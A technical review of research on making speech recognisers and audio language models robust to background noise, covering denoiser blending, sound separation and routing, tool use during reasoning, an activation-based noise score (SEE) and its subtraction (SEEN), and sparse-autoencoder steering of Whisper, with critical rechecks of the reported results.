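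The table gives the WERs, in per cent, for 1,320 real recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions. MP-SENet and Demucs are neural denoisers.

| Denoiser | Recogniser | Original | Denoised | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-SENet | Whisper | 6.48 | 15.75 | 5.86 |
| MP-SENet | Parakeet | 6.22 | 14.72 | 5.55 |
| MP-SENet | wav2vec 2.0 | 42.24 | 30.91 | 24.03 |
| Demucs | Whisper | 6.48 | 29.65 | 6.60 |
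| Demucs | Parakeet | 6.22 | 27.58 | 6.10 |
| Demucs | wav2vec 2.0 | 42.24 | 58.99 | 35.84 |

The blend did better than both the original and the denoised audio in five of the six cases, even where the denoised audio was far worse than the original. Across all 18 combinations of denoiser, recogniser and test set, the blend did slightly worse than the original in three, all with Demucs and a recogniser that was already robust.

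Li and colleagues also tried using only the version with the higher confidence. On these real recordings, that did worse than blending in all six cases. Confidence is sometimes misleading, and this method then uses only the worse version. Choosing a new weight for each moment of the recording did not help either.

Focus-Then-Listen uses the same blending weight for every speech request, but its value of 0.5 is sensible. Where a denoiser would cut a time-frequency cell by 20 dB, an equal blend of the original and denoised audio cuts it by only about 5 dB. This is similar to the light denoising setting that worked best for Whisper in tests by Huo and colleagues.

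### Results on transcription and sound tagging

Yin and colleagues tested the system on SSEU-Bench, which *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?* (Yin and Choi, 2025) introduced to measure how speech and other sounds interfere. It mixes sentences from 104 speakers with background recordings from six settings, such as homes, restaurants and metro stations. One task is to transcribe the speech, and the other, called tagging, is to name the background sounds in the model's own words. A text-embedding model compares these names with 18 known classes to produce the confidence scores needed to calculate mean average precision.

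The table shows percentage scores without and with Focus-Then-Listen. Higher scores are better for tagging. The SNR compares the wanted sound with the unwanted sound, so speech is the noise in the tagging columns.

| Model | WER at -10 dB | Tagging at 0 dB | Tagging at -10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27.45 → 25.39 | 31.00 → 38.19 | 27.36 → 31.56 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 31.67 → 28.41 | 17.54 → 27.88 | 16.34 → 20.75 |
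| Qwen3-Omni | 20.42 → 18.61 | 34.84 → 40.32 | 31.33 → 37.27 |

The gains in transcription are consistent but small. Audio Flamingo 3 had a WER of 2.18% on speech alone, so the treatment removed only 8% of the errors the noise had added. Perfect separation would have raised the SNR to -4 dB, and the untreated model already had a WER of only 10.45% at -5 dB. With the treatment, its WER was 25.39%, roughly what we would expect from turning the noise down by half a decibel. The separator's mistakes seem to have cancelled most of the benefit.

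Tagging improved much more. At 0 dB, the treatment recovered 92% of the loss for Audio Flamingo 3 and 55% for Fun-Audio-Chat. It did negligible harm on clean audio, raising WER by at most 0.07 points and lowering the tagging score by at most 0.16 points.

The two tasks call for different weights. The next table shows the effect of the weight at -10 dB for two of the models.

| Weight of separated track | Audio Flamingo 3, WER | Audio Flamingo 3, tagging | Fun-Audio-Chat, WER | Fun-Audio-Chat, tagging |
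|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untreated) | 27.45 | 27.36 | 31.67 | 16.34 |
| 0.1 | 26.73 | 27.70 | 30.78 | 16.31 |
| 0.5 | 25.39 | 29.29 | 28.41 | 17.39 |
| 0.9 | 31.15 | 31.56 | 35.63 | 20.75 |
| 1.0 | 37.50 | 31.94 | 44.41 | 29.30 |

Without blending, the separated speech raised Audio Flamingo 3's WER by ten points, much as the standard denoisers did in other tests. For tagging, the separated track worked best with none of the original recording mixed in. Fun-Audio-Chat improved more when the original's share of the mix fell from one tenth to zero than when it fell from all to one tenth. In recordings at -10 dB, where the speech is 10 dB louder than the other sounds, giving the separated track a weight of 0.9 makes the speech up to 20 dB quieter, which leaves the other sounds up to 10 dB louder than the speech. Fun-Audio-Chat scored 21.27 on untreated recordings at +10 dB, close to the 20.75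 in the table, so even faint speech seems to distract it.

Yin and colleagues nevertheless chose a weight of 0.9, which leaves some of the speech in place if the router wrongly outputs "non-speech". A weight of 1.0 would remove nearly every word in that case.

The reported results come from the same benchmark used to choose both weights, which makes the gains look slightly better than they would on new data. The benchmark also hardly tests the router, because each task uses one fixed instruction, and the tagging instruction explicitly tells the model to ignore speech. The results therefore show how well the separator and the blend work once the system has correctly identified which sounds to keep.

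### Better separation, worse transcripts

Yin and colleagues compared SNSep with SAM-Audio and with SE-Mamba, a speech denoiser that outputs only speech. To get a non-speech track for SE-Mamba, they subtracted its output from the recording. The results are for Audio Flamingo 3, with blending.

| Separator | WER at 0 dB | WER at -10 dB | Tagging at 0 dB | Tagging at -10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.73 | 27.45 | 31.00 | 27.36 |
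| SAM-Audio | 4.93 | 28.72 | 35.56 | 31.98 |
| SE-Mamba | 4.08 | 23.83 | 36.74 | 33.67 |
| SNSep | 4.61 | 25.39 | 38.19 | 31.56 |

SNSep separated the sounds slightly more accurately than SE-Mamba in most conditions, as measured by signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), but SE-Mamba gave the lower WER at all five noise levels. SE-Mamba might do better still with a different weight, since the team chose 0.5 using SNSep.

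In one example, a sentence mixed with noise at 5 dB had a WER of 10.71% when the recording was left untreated. SNSep's speech track had a higher SDR than SE-Mamba's (8.48 against 7.99 dB), but its WER was 3.57%, while SE-Mamba's track gave a perfect transcript. SNSep had weakened a low-frequency band that carries the voice's pitch. Blending in the untreated recording restored the band and brought the WER to zero, although the SDR fell to 6.45 dB. This is a single example, and the two separators' transcripts probably differ by only one word.

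On this evidence, SE-Mamba is the better choice for transcription. For tagging, SNSep did better from 10 to 0 dB, and SE-Mamba did better at -5 and -10 dB.

### When the request is less explicit

Most users don't tell an assistant which sounds to ignore. Yin and colleagues built a harder test, MMAU-Pro-Ctrl, from 130 questions about speech and 130 about other sounds in MMAU-Pro, an audio reasoning benchmark. They added the recordings from one set to those of the other as noise, and Qwen3-Omni answered the questions.

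With Qwen3-8B as the router, the system made the expected choice for 23.8% of the speech questions and none of the non-speech questions. The router output "mixture" for every non-speech question, so the audio went through untreated. With ChatGPT 5.2, the system made the expected choice for 88.5% of the speech questions and 47.7% of the non-speech questions. The table shows Qwen3-Omni's percentage accuracy on the non-speech questions.

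| Router | Clean | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | -5 dB | -10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 43.1 | 35.4 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 35.4 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 34.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 43.1 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 38.5 |
| Always correct | 42.3 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 38.5 |

Each of the 130 questions is worth 0.77 points, so the gains with ChatGPT 5.2 under noise amount to three to nine questions. At -10 dB, the gain was five questions. If the treatment corrected ten answers and spoiled five, the 95% interval would run from about -3 to +13 questions. Without the treatment, the model answered four more questions correctly at 5 dB than at 10 dB, where there was less noise, which is another sign of scatter in the scores. Scores were higher with the treatment at all five levels, but these gains are not independent because they come from the same questions.

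A router that always made the expected choice did no better than ChatGPT 5.2, which made it less than half the time. Yin and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions are more sensitive to distortion and missing context. The scoring of the router may also be too strict. It counts "mixture" as an error even when a question doesn't specify which sounds matter, although the router is instructed to give that answer when in doubt.

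Accuracy on the speech questions stayed close to 75% with or without noise, so there was little lost accuracy for any treatment to recover. Some noise clips were shorter than the speech and covered only part of it. Other questions may be answerable from the text alone, as some in MMAU are.

The choice between speech and non-speech is also coarse. The speech track includes bystanders' voices as well as the user's, so the system offers little help in a crowded café. If a request concerns both speech and background sounds, the system does not clean the audio. The *AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes a more flexible separator, which takes the instruction as input and can keep or remove individual speakers. But like SAM-Audio, it generates its output, so it could also add sounds that were not in the recording.

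### Calling tools while reasoning

Focus-Then-Listen makes one choice about which sounds to keep, before the audio language model receives anything. *Thinking with Sound* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model examine the recording first and then write a tool call, such as a request for denoising, in the middle of its reasoning. A program applies the tool, the audio encoder processes the changed recording, and the model continues, for up to five steps. This requires no extra training but takes about 2.3 times as long as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

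The reported gains are very large. The team altered 1,000 recordings with noise, echo, and changes in pitch and speed, then asked models to choose the speaker's emotion from seven options. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 47.65% on the clean recordings and 12.36% on the altered ones. With tools, it scored 48.97% on the altered recordings.

The untreated score of 12.36% looks too low to be the effect of noise alone. Random guessing would give about 14%, and the added noise was never louder than the speech. Each type of alteration had a 30% chance of being applied. If they were applied independently, about a quarter of the recordings had no alteration, and the model's usual accuracy on those would account for nearly all of the score. Answers in the wrong format, or a deliberate selection of difficult recordings, could explain the low score. The smaller 3B model also did better with tools on the altered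 recordings (52.17%) than on the clean ones (51.43%), which cleaning alone should not achieve.

Removing the denoising tools lowered the 7B model's score from 48.97% to 33.17%, so the tools probably helped. But the experiment had no control that ran the same denoiser on every recording, so we can't tell how much the model's choice of tools adds.

Later work shows that the choice also matters for tools that return measurements as text. In *AuTAgent*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio the output of six such tools, including a speech recogniser and a tempo estimator. Using all six at once lowered accuracy on MMAU from 50.0% to 40.9%. They then trained a second model to select tools, rewarding it when the selected tools corrected a wrong answer and penalising it when they made a right answer wrong. This raised accuracy to 54.2%.

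Stronger models have less to gain from audio tools. *Audio-Mind* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that calls tools, including denoising and separation, only when the model's first description of the audio leaves a gap. The system scored 80.4% on MMAR's 1,000 questions, while its audio model, Qwen3.5-Omni, scored 78.9% when answering directly. An older tool-using system built on the same model scored 70.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that it lost information by basing its final answer on text summaries. Audio-Mind gives the model the original recording again for the final answer, so a bad tool result does not replace the original sound. Neither team added noise to its test recordings, so these results concern tool use in general, not robustness to noise.

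## Detecting noise from the model's own activations

In *Thinking with Sound*, the audio language model chose when to clean a recording. A separate program could make that choice if it could measure how strongly noise affects the model's activations. Signal Embedding Energy (SEE), from Zhang, Tian and colleagues, measures this as the share of an input's activation energy that lies in the noise subspace, the directions that are active for noise but hardly active for clean audio.

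### Finding the noise directions

An engineer calibrates SEE once for each model, using a set of clean requests and a set of recordings that contain only noise. Zhang and colleagues used 50 noise segments, at a level equivalent to an SNR of 0 dB. The program runs every recording through the model and averages the activations of each layer ℓ over time:

$$\mathbf{a}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{A}_\ell(x)_t$$

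Here A_ℓ(x)_t is the layer's activation at moment t, and T is the number of moments. A recording of any length thus becomes one vector per layer. The vectors of the M clean recordings form the rows of a matrix S_ℓ, and those of M noise recordings form the rows of N_ℓ.

Two criteria determine which layers to use. The first is the magnitude of the difference between the two matrices, and the second is how well their directions agree:

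$$M_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(S_\ell(i,j)-N_\ell(i,j)\big)^2}, \qquad D_\ell = \frac{\left|\sum_{i,j} S_\ell(i,j)\,N_\ell(i,j)\right|}{\lVert S_\ell\rVert\,\lVert N_\ell\rVert}$$

The program finds the first layer where both values exceed their averages over all layers, and keeps that layer and all later ones. It kept layers 23 onward for Qwen2.5-Omni, 18 onward for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and 27 onward for Step-Audio-2-mini. All of these layers are in the audio encoder, so a program could compute the score before the language backbone generates any text.

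The second criterion is surprising because Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for discrepancies in magnitude and direction, but a high D_ℓ means that clean audio and noise point in similar directions.

The next step, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions in each matrix. Each row is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the layer. The first direction is the one along which the arrows have the greatest total squared length. Each later direction has the greatest total squared length among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The square root of each total is a singular value. According to the paper's appendix, the program keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the energy.

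Many of the main noise directions also matter for clean audio. The program therefore compares each noise direction v with every main clean direction u and keeps v only if

$$\max_{u}\,\left|\cos(v,u)\right| < 0.1$$

The surviving directions are the columns of a matrix Q_ℓ and span the noise subspace.

For example, suppose a model has three-dimensional activations. Its average activations are (4,0,0) and (0,2,0) for two clean recordings, and (2,0,0) and (0,0,1) for two noise recordings. The main clean directions are then (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and the main noise directions are (1,0,0) and (0,0,1). The program discards (1,0,0) from the noise directions because it is also a clean direction, and keeps (0,0,1).

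This selection can discard useful information. Suppose noise recordings average about (4,0,3), so the main noise direction is (0.8,0,0.6). Its cosine with (1,0,0) is 0.8, so the program drops it, including its third component, 0.6, which clean audio never has. This could well happen in practice because the method doesn't subtract the average activation before the decomposition, so the first direction in each set will usually lie close to that set's average.

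The test can also let through directions that matter for clean audio. For example, a noise direction may have a cosine of just under 0.1 with each of 25 clean directions. The squares of these cosines add up to nearly 0.25, so almost a quarter of its energy lies in the space that clean audio uses.

### Computing the score

For a new recording, the program measures how much of each activation's energy, or squared length, lies in the noise subspace. It averages this share over time, and then over the set of kept layers, written L*:

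$$\mathrm{SEE}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert \mathbf{A}_\ell(x)_t\,Q_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{A}_\ell(x)_t\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SEE}(x) = \frac{1}{|L^\star|}\sum_{\ell\in L^\star}\mathrm{SEE}_\ell(x)$$

The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominators here and in D_ℓ to avoid division by zero. In the three-dimensional model, the activation (3,0,1) has a component of 1 along the noise direction (0,0,1), so its noise energy is 1. Its total energy is 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, so the noise share is 1/10. If the activation at the next moment is (3,0,3), the share is 9/18, and the average over the two moments is 0.3.

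By this formula, SEE can't exceed 1. Singular value decomposition produces directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, so the energy along some of them is at most the total. Yet the reported averages run from 0.35 for clean music to 11.15 for music with machine noise. Neither the formulas nor the algorithms in the paper contain a scaling factor that would explain this.

The scores may be percentages, which would mean that white noise at -10 dB raises the noise share of Qwen's activations on music from 0.35% to about 2.5%. That is plausible, and checking the team's public code should confirm the unit. Until then, the scores are best treated as being in an arbitrary unit, as they are below.

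### How well SEE follows the noise

Zhang and colleagues tested SEE on the three models with 300 questions each about music, everyday sounds and speech, at seven SNRs from 30 to -10 dB. For each model and type of question, they calculated the correlation between average SEE and generation success rate (GSR), which is how often the model's answers agreed with its answers on clean audio. The nine correlations ranged from -0.96 to -1.00, where -1 means that the seven points lie exactly on a falling line.

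The team also tried three kinds of noise that were not in the calibration set: animals, a shower and wind. Without added noise, the average SEE was 1.212. The table shows how it changed with each kind of noise.

| SNR | White noise | Crowd | Traffic | Machines | Animals (new) | Shower (new) | Wind (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 1.767 | 1.709 | 1.633 | 2.106 | 1.462 | 1.503 | 1.402 |
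| 0 dB | 2.052 | 2.287 | 2.324 | 2.808 | 1.544 | 1.536 | 1.551 |
| -10 dB | 2.436 | 3.101 | 3.481 | 3.306 | 1.797 | 1.586 | 1.921 |

Encouragingly, the score rises with every kind of noise. But it rises much less for new noises than for familiar ones, though the paper calls the scores for new noises only "slightly lower". At -10 dB, the average rise in SEE above the clean level was only 30% as large for new noises as for familiar ones. Shower noise with ten times the power of the wanted sound scored 1.586, less than any familiar noise with a tenth of its power. A detector with a threshold of 1.6 would miss this shower noise but detect mild traffic noise.

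The table also leaves out speech. Its figures for the four familiar noises are exactly the averages of Qwen's scores on music and everyday sounds in the appendix. For speech with white noise, the appendix gives 1.839 for clean recordings, 2.007 at 10 dB, 1.798 at 0 dB and 1.768 at -10 dB, so the score was lower with the loudest noise than with none. In eight of the appendix's 36 combinations of model, type of question and noise, the score falls at some step as the noise gets louder, although Zhang and colleagues write that it increases progressively in all of them.

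### The choice of layers

To check the layer selection, the team recalculated SEE with other sets of layers. The table shows average scores on clean and noisy audio.

| Model | First third | Middle third | All layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o | 0.002 → 0.126 | 0.004 → 0.270 | 0.004 → 0.456 | 0.763 → 1.777 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.001 → 0.024 | 0.000 → 0.005 | 0.015 → 1.751 | 0.633 → 1.972 |
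| Step-Audio-2-mini | 0.005 → 0.312 | 0.022 → 0.661 | 0.092 → 5.233 | 2.489 → 3.878 |

The early and middle layers contain few directions that pass the cosine test, so their scores are small. Zhang and colleagues reject using all layers because the size of the change varies too much between models. But a detector only has to separate clean from noisy audio within one model, and the all-layers version looks better for that. Its score for Qwen rises more than a hundredfold, while the score from the selected layers only triples. Whether this makes it a better detector depends on how much scores vary between recordings, which can't be seen from these averages.

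The all-layers figures also can't be plain averages of the same layer scores. Qwen's selected layers average 0.633 on clean audio. Even if only one layer in 24 were selected, the average over all layers would be at least 0.633/24 ≈ 0.026, but the table gives 0.015. The calibration or scaling must have differed between the two calculations, which weakens the comparison.

### What the correlations show

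SEE rises and GSR falls as the SNR drops, so the two will correlate strongly even if they are only weakly related on a given recording. Qwen's GSR on music at -10 dB was 76%, so 24% of the answers differed from those on clean audio. If all 300 recordings had the same SEE at that level, the average would still fit the line, but SEE could not be used to tell which answers had changed.

Simpler measures do about as well on these averages. For Qwen on music, GSR has a correlation of -0.99 with SEE, 0.92 with the SNR in decibels, and 0.995 with the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy embeddings, which is taken from the paper's tables. SEE's advantage over cosine similarity is that it doesn't need a clean copy of the recording, which a system in use never has.

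A test with partial noise gives better evidence for SEE. Zhang and colleagues inserted noise at -10 dB at random places in each recording, for a quarter or half of its length. They predicted GSR from SEE, evidently using a straight line fitted to the seven original noise levels. The six predictions for partial noise were off by between 0.13 and 1.40 percentage points. In one case, noise lasting half the recording lowered GSR on speech to 73.33%, compared with 77.67% for continuous noise. SEE was correspondingly higher, at 1.56 compared with 1.39 for continuous noise.

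So SEE can predict average damage in conditions that weren't used to fit the line, as long as the damage comes from added noise of a familiar kind. These averages are over 300 recordings, so they don't show that SEE predicts failure on a single recording. Testing that would require holding the SNR constant and comparing the scores of recordings whose answers changed with the scores of those whose answers didn't.

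### SEE as a judge of denoisers

If SEE measured how badly a recording will affect the model, it could replace slow tests of denoisers on thousands of questions. The next table shows the results of trying this for Qwen on music questions at -10 dB. The predicted GSR comes from the same straight line as above.

| Treatment | SEE | GSR predicted from SEE (%) | Actual GSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.455 | 75.8 | 76.00 |
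| Fourier method | 0.604 | 93.4 | 71.67 |
| Wavelet method | 0.391 | 95.4 | 67.67 |
| SEGAN | 2.330 | 77.0 | 71.00 |
| DFL | 0.614 | 93.3 | 67.33 |

The prediction fails for every denoiser, and for three of them by more than 20 points. The wavelet method brought SEE almost down to the clean-music level (0.354), but its GSR was nearly the lowest in the table. Selecting a denoiser by SEE would have led to the wavelet method, although leaving the recording alone was the best choice.

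The same thing happened with the other models and questions. Denoising lowered SEE in 32 of the 36 combinations of model, type of question and denoiser, but GSR did not rise in any of them.

If "raw" means noisy, this contradicts the paper's statement that denoised inputs "generally exhibit higher SEE than raw inputs". With transcription included, denoising lowered SEE in 39 of 48 comparisons. The statement does hold if "raw" means clean, since denoised inputs also had higher SEE than clean recordings in 39 of the 48 cases. The denoisers usually removed some of the noise that SEE measures, but not all of it.

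SEE misses the rest of the damage because it measures only the directions that noise excites. If a denoiser deletes a violin along with the hiss, little noise is left and the score is low, but the model can no longer answer a question about the violin. In the three-dimensional example, an activation that shrinks from (3,0,1) to (1,0,0) loses two thirds of its useful component, yet its SEE improves from 0.1 to zero. The team's treatment, SEEN, subtracts the components that SEE measures. It lowers the score to 0.015 on the same music questions but raises GSR by only one point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SEE has limited use in evaluating SEEN.

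### Interpretable features in Whisper and HuBERT

The directions that SEE finds have no labels, so you can't tell from a high score whether the noise is a crowd or a drill. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that correspond to recognisable sounds. They studied HuBERT, a speech model trained on recordings without transcripts, and the encoder of Whisper small.

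Each activation in Whisper small has 768 numbers, and most of these numbers respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation x as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets all but the largest values to zero, so only about 50 of the 6,144 values in f(x), called features, are active at any moment. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features can be active together, each tends to specialise. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on nearly 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

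Some features respond to laughter, sighs, sneezes or whispering. A captioning model helped to identify others that respond to alarms, beeping or birdsong. But the features often match these sounds only roughly. The best whispering feature had an F1 score of 0.6, and no single feature reliably picked out breathing or animal sounds. The features also depend partly on the random starting point of training. When the team retrained HuBERT's autoencoders from a different one, only 7% of the features in the first layer had a close match in the new set, compared with 70% in the tenth.

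The team also used the features to classify recordings, for example as clean or noisy speech. For such two-way tasks, 10 to 150 features held most of the relevant information, but erasing it completely required removing about 2,000. Noise thus seems to affect many features, which makes it much easier to detect than to remove.

### Steering Whisper away from false detections

Whisper sometimes outputs fluent text for recordings that contain no speech. It also estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues counted a false detection whenever this estimate was below 50% for a non-speech recording. They trained a simple classifier to predict false detections from the features, then shifted each of the 100 features with the most weight by α in the direction associated with fewer false detections. The autoencoder's decoder turned the altered features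 back into an activation, which replaced the original.

The table gives false detections on three collections of non-speech sound and the WER on clean speech, all in per cent.

| | Ordinary Whisper | Autoencoder without steering | Steering, α = 1 | Steering, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN (noise) | 33 | 31 | 12 | 0 |
| FSD50k (sound events) | 27 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| WHAM | 51 | 36 | 14 | 3 |
| WER | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 98.4 |

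With α = 1, steering cut false detections by about 70% on average but raised WER by 0.4 points. With α = 3, it eliminated nearly all false detections, but Whisper could hardly transcribe anything.

The 70% overstates the effect of the steering itself. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature already lowered the average rate from 37% to 30%. This accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, and Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues say this effect needs further study. The measure is also based on Whisper's own estimate, not on whether Whisper wrote any words.

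### Predicting failure on single recordings

A follow-up by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, comes closer to the test that SEE lacks. It tested whether activations can predict which non-speech recordings Whisper will treat as speech. The study used Whisper's default filter, which discards a result only if the estimated probability of no speech is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the transcribed words is below -1. The filter let through 72.6% of the non-speech test recordings with Whisper small and 86.8% with Whisper large-v3.

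Failure rates depend heavily on how failure is defined. Whisper small failed on 27% of sound events from FSD50k under the rule in *AudioSAE* and on about 80% under this one, although the two selections of recordings differ somewhat.

The detector is a logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the averaged activations in one layer and converts it to a probability. The AUC measures the detector's quality as the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the AUC averaged over all layers for unmodified activations.

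| Whisper model | Training recordings | UrbanSound8K | WHAM | FSD50k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | MUSAN only (930) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| small | All three collections (61,896) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| large-v3 | MUSAN only (930) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| large-v3 | All three collections (61,896) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

A detector trained on MUSAN alone did little better than chance on most other noise. Training on all three collections improved detection greatly, even on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds not used in training. The larger training set had both more recordings and more variety, so either could explain the improvement. Later layers did better than the average across layers, and the last few did best. Autoencoder features worked about as well as unmodified activations, and slightly better for large-v3. Using 50 to 100 features was enough.

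Aparin, Popov and colleagues also steered the features, with more serious side effects than in the earlier paper. In large-v3, steering two layers lowered the failure rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, but it raised the WER on clean English speech from 2.11% to 3.70%. On one Chinese test, the character error rate, the equivalent measure for characters, rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, partly because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese.

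These experiments concern speech recognisers. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the language backbone of Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, and had other models name the features. Experts listened to the matching recordings and rated the names of 50 features 4.29 out of 5 on average. *AR&D* does not test noise detection, but named features could solve a problem that SEE does not address. A program could compare a feature name such as "dog barking" with the user's question and raise an alarm only if the dog is irrelevant.

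### What a deployed detector needs

Using SEE to detect noise requires a threshold, and an engineer would have to set a new one after every calibration because the scale of the scores changes. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated SEE with white noise, clean speech scored 0.66 on Qwen and noisy speech scored 1.63. After calibration with crowd noise, clean speech scored 3.12.

Even with one calibration, the right threshold can depend on the content. In Step-Audio-2-mini, clean everyday sounds scored 7.88, while music with noise at 10 dB scored between 6.78 and 7.62. A threshold low enough to flag the noisy music would also flag most clean everyday sounds.

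Like the SNR, SEE is an average over the whole recording, so it can hide a short noise. In Qwen, music scored 0.43 with faint noise (30 dB) and 2.45 with loud noise (-10 dB). A crash that loud lasting 0.3 seconds affects only 1% of a 30-second recording, so it raises the average from 0.43 to about 0.45. The formula computes a share for every moment before averaging, so a detector could instead use the highest average over any half-second. This maximum would need its own threshold, because longer recordings have more chances to reach a high value by accident.

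The engineer then needs to know how many failures the detector catches and how often it raises a false alarm. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.80 catches about 46% of failures when it raises false alarms for 10% of successes. If noise spoils the answers to 50 of 1,000 recordings, the detector catches 23 of these and raises 95 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five is correct.

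To estimate these rates, the engineer needs recordings from the actual setting that have known answers and weren't used for calibration. SEE also needs noise-only recordings from that setting. Zhang and colleagues note that these are easier to collect where there are few kinds of noise. A carmaker can record its own engines, while the developer of a phone assistant can't anticipate every place people will use it. The results for the shower and for the MUSAN-trained detector suggest that the engineer should recheck a detector whenever the noise changes.

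Finally, the system needs a useful response when the detector flags a recording. It can ask the user to repeat the request, decline to answer, or treat the recording. Treating only the flagged recordings can make an imperfect treatment worthwhile. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings are noisy, and a treatment corrects a net 10% of the answers on these but spoils 3% of the answers on the clean ones. Treating every recording gains 10 correct answers and loses 27. If the detector flags 60% of the noisy recordings and 10% of the clean ones, treating only those gains 6 and loses about 3.

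This only works if the treatment helps on the flagged recordings, and the four denoisers in the SEE paper generally did not help. A lower SEE after treatment also doesn't show that the treatment worked, since the wavelet method lowered SEE while making the answers worse.

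## Removing noise inside the model

A detector is useful only if the system can treat the recordings it flags effectively. Zhang and colleagues developed a treatment called Signal Embedding Energy Neutralization (SEEN), which uses the same noise directions as their SEE score. SEEN subtracts the part of each activation that lies in the noise subspace and leaves the recording and the model's weights unchanged. A later method, LTM-AE, instead pulls the audio embeddings toward stored examples of the sound the user wants.

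### How SEEN works

Each treated layer ℓ has a matrix Q_ℓ, whose columns are the directions that noise excites and clean audio hardly uses. While the model processes a recording, SEEN computes

$$\mathbf{C}_\ell = \mathbf{A}_\ell\,Q_\ell Q_\ell^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{A}}_\ell = \mathbf{A}_\ell - \lambda\,\mathbf{C}_\ell$$

Multiplying the activations A_ℓ by Q_ℓ gives their components along the noise directions. Multiplying these components by the transpose of Q_ℓ turns them back into vectors of the original dimension. The program scales these vectors by λ and subtracts them from A_ℓ, and the model continues with the result.

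Suppose the only noise direction is (0,0,1) and the activation is (3,0,1). The noise component is then (0,0,1). Setting λ to 0.5 changes the activation to (3,0,0.5), and the default λ of 1 changes it to (3,0,0). Setting λ to 1.2 overshoots and gives (3,0,−0.2).

SEEN changes the activations in the same late layers of the audio encoder that SEE measures. Subtracting noise at the first of these layers also changes the input to the later ones. The noise directions for those later layers come from calibration runs without any subtraction, so they may fit the changed activations less well.

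SEEN adds almost no processing time, though Zhang and colleagues state that it adds none. Fifty noise recordings give at most 50 noise directions per layer. For activations of 1,280 numbers, the two matrix products need at most 128,000 multiplications per activation, less than 1% of the work in a typical encoder layer of that width.

### SEEN against four denoisers

The main test used 300 questions of each type at a signal-to-noise ratio of -10 dB. The table shows the generation success rate (GSR), which here is apparently the percentage of answers that agree with the untreated model's answers on clean audio. The last column shows the GSR when SEEN treats clean recordings.

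| Model and questions | None | Fourier | Wavelet | SEGAN | DFL | SEEN | SEEN, clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o, music | 84.33 | 84.33 | 82.00 | 82.67 | 82.00 | 85.00 | 99.00 |
| MiniCPM-o, everyday sounds | 74.33 | 72.00 | 70.33 | 73.00 | 73.67 | 75.27 | 98.67 |
| MiniCPM-o, speech | 79.67 | 75.33 | 70.67 | 69.00 | 72.67 | 80.00 | 98.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, music | 76.00 | 71.67 | 67.67 | 71.00 | 67.33 | 76.99 | 97.67 |
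| Qwen2.5-Omni, everyday sounds | 70.67 | 64.33 | 63.00 | 58.67 | 60.00 | 72.00 | 99.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, speech | 77.67 | 68.00 | 68.00 | 64.67 | 65.33 | 78.33 | 99.00 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, music | 82.33 | 79.00 | 77.67 | 78.00 | 75.67 | 82.67 | 98.00 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, everyday sounds | 77.67 | 76.00 | 71.33 | 73.67 | 72.33 | 78.33 | 99.00 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, speech | 73.33 | 66.33 | 55.67 | 60.67 | 62.00 | 74.00 | 96.33 |
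| Mean | 77.33 | 73.00 | 69.59 | 70.15 | 70.11 | 78.07 | 98.37 |

The paper's main result is that SEEN beats existing denoisers by 6.7%. Most of this advantage arises because the denoisers lower the model's scores. In the table, SEEN scores an average of 7.4 points higher than the four denoisers, while untreated recordings score 6.6 points higher. The paper's main table of denoisers omits the untreated scores, and the full set appears only in an appendix.

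SEEN scores 0.7 points higher on average than no treatment, a gain of between one and four questions out of 300. In a separate test of Qwen with four kinds of noise, the average gain was 0.5 points. With traffic noise, the Fourier method did slightly better than SEEN, at 68.44% against 68.00%.

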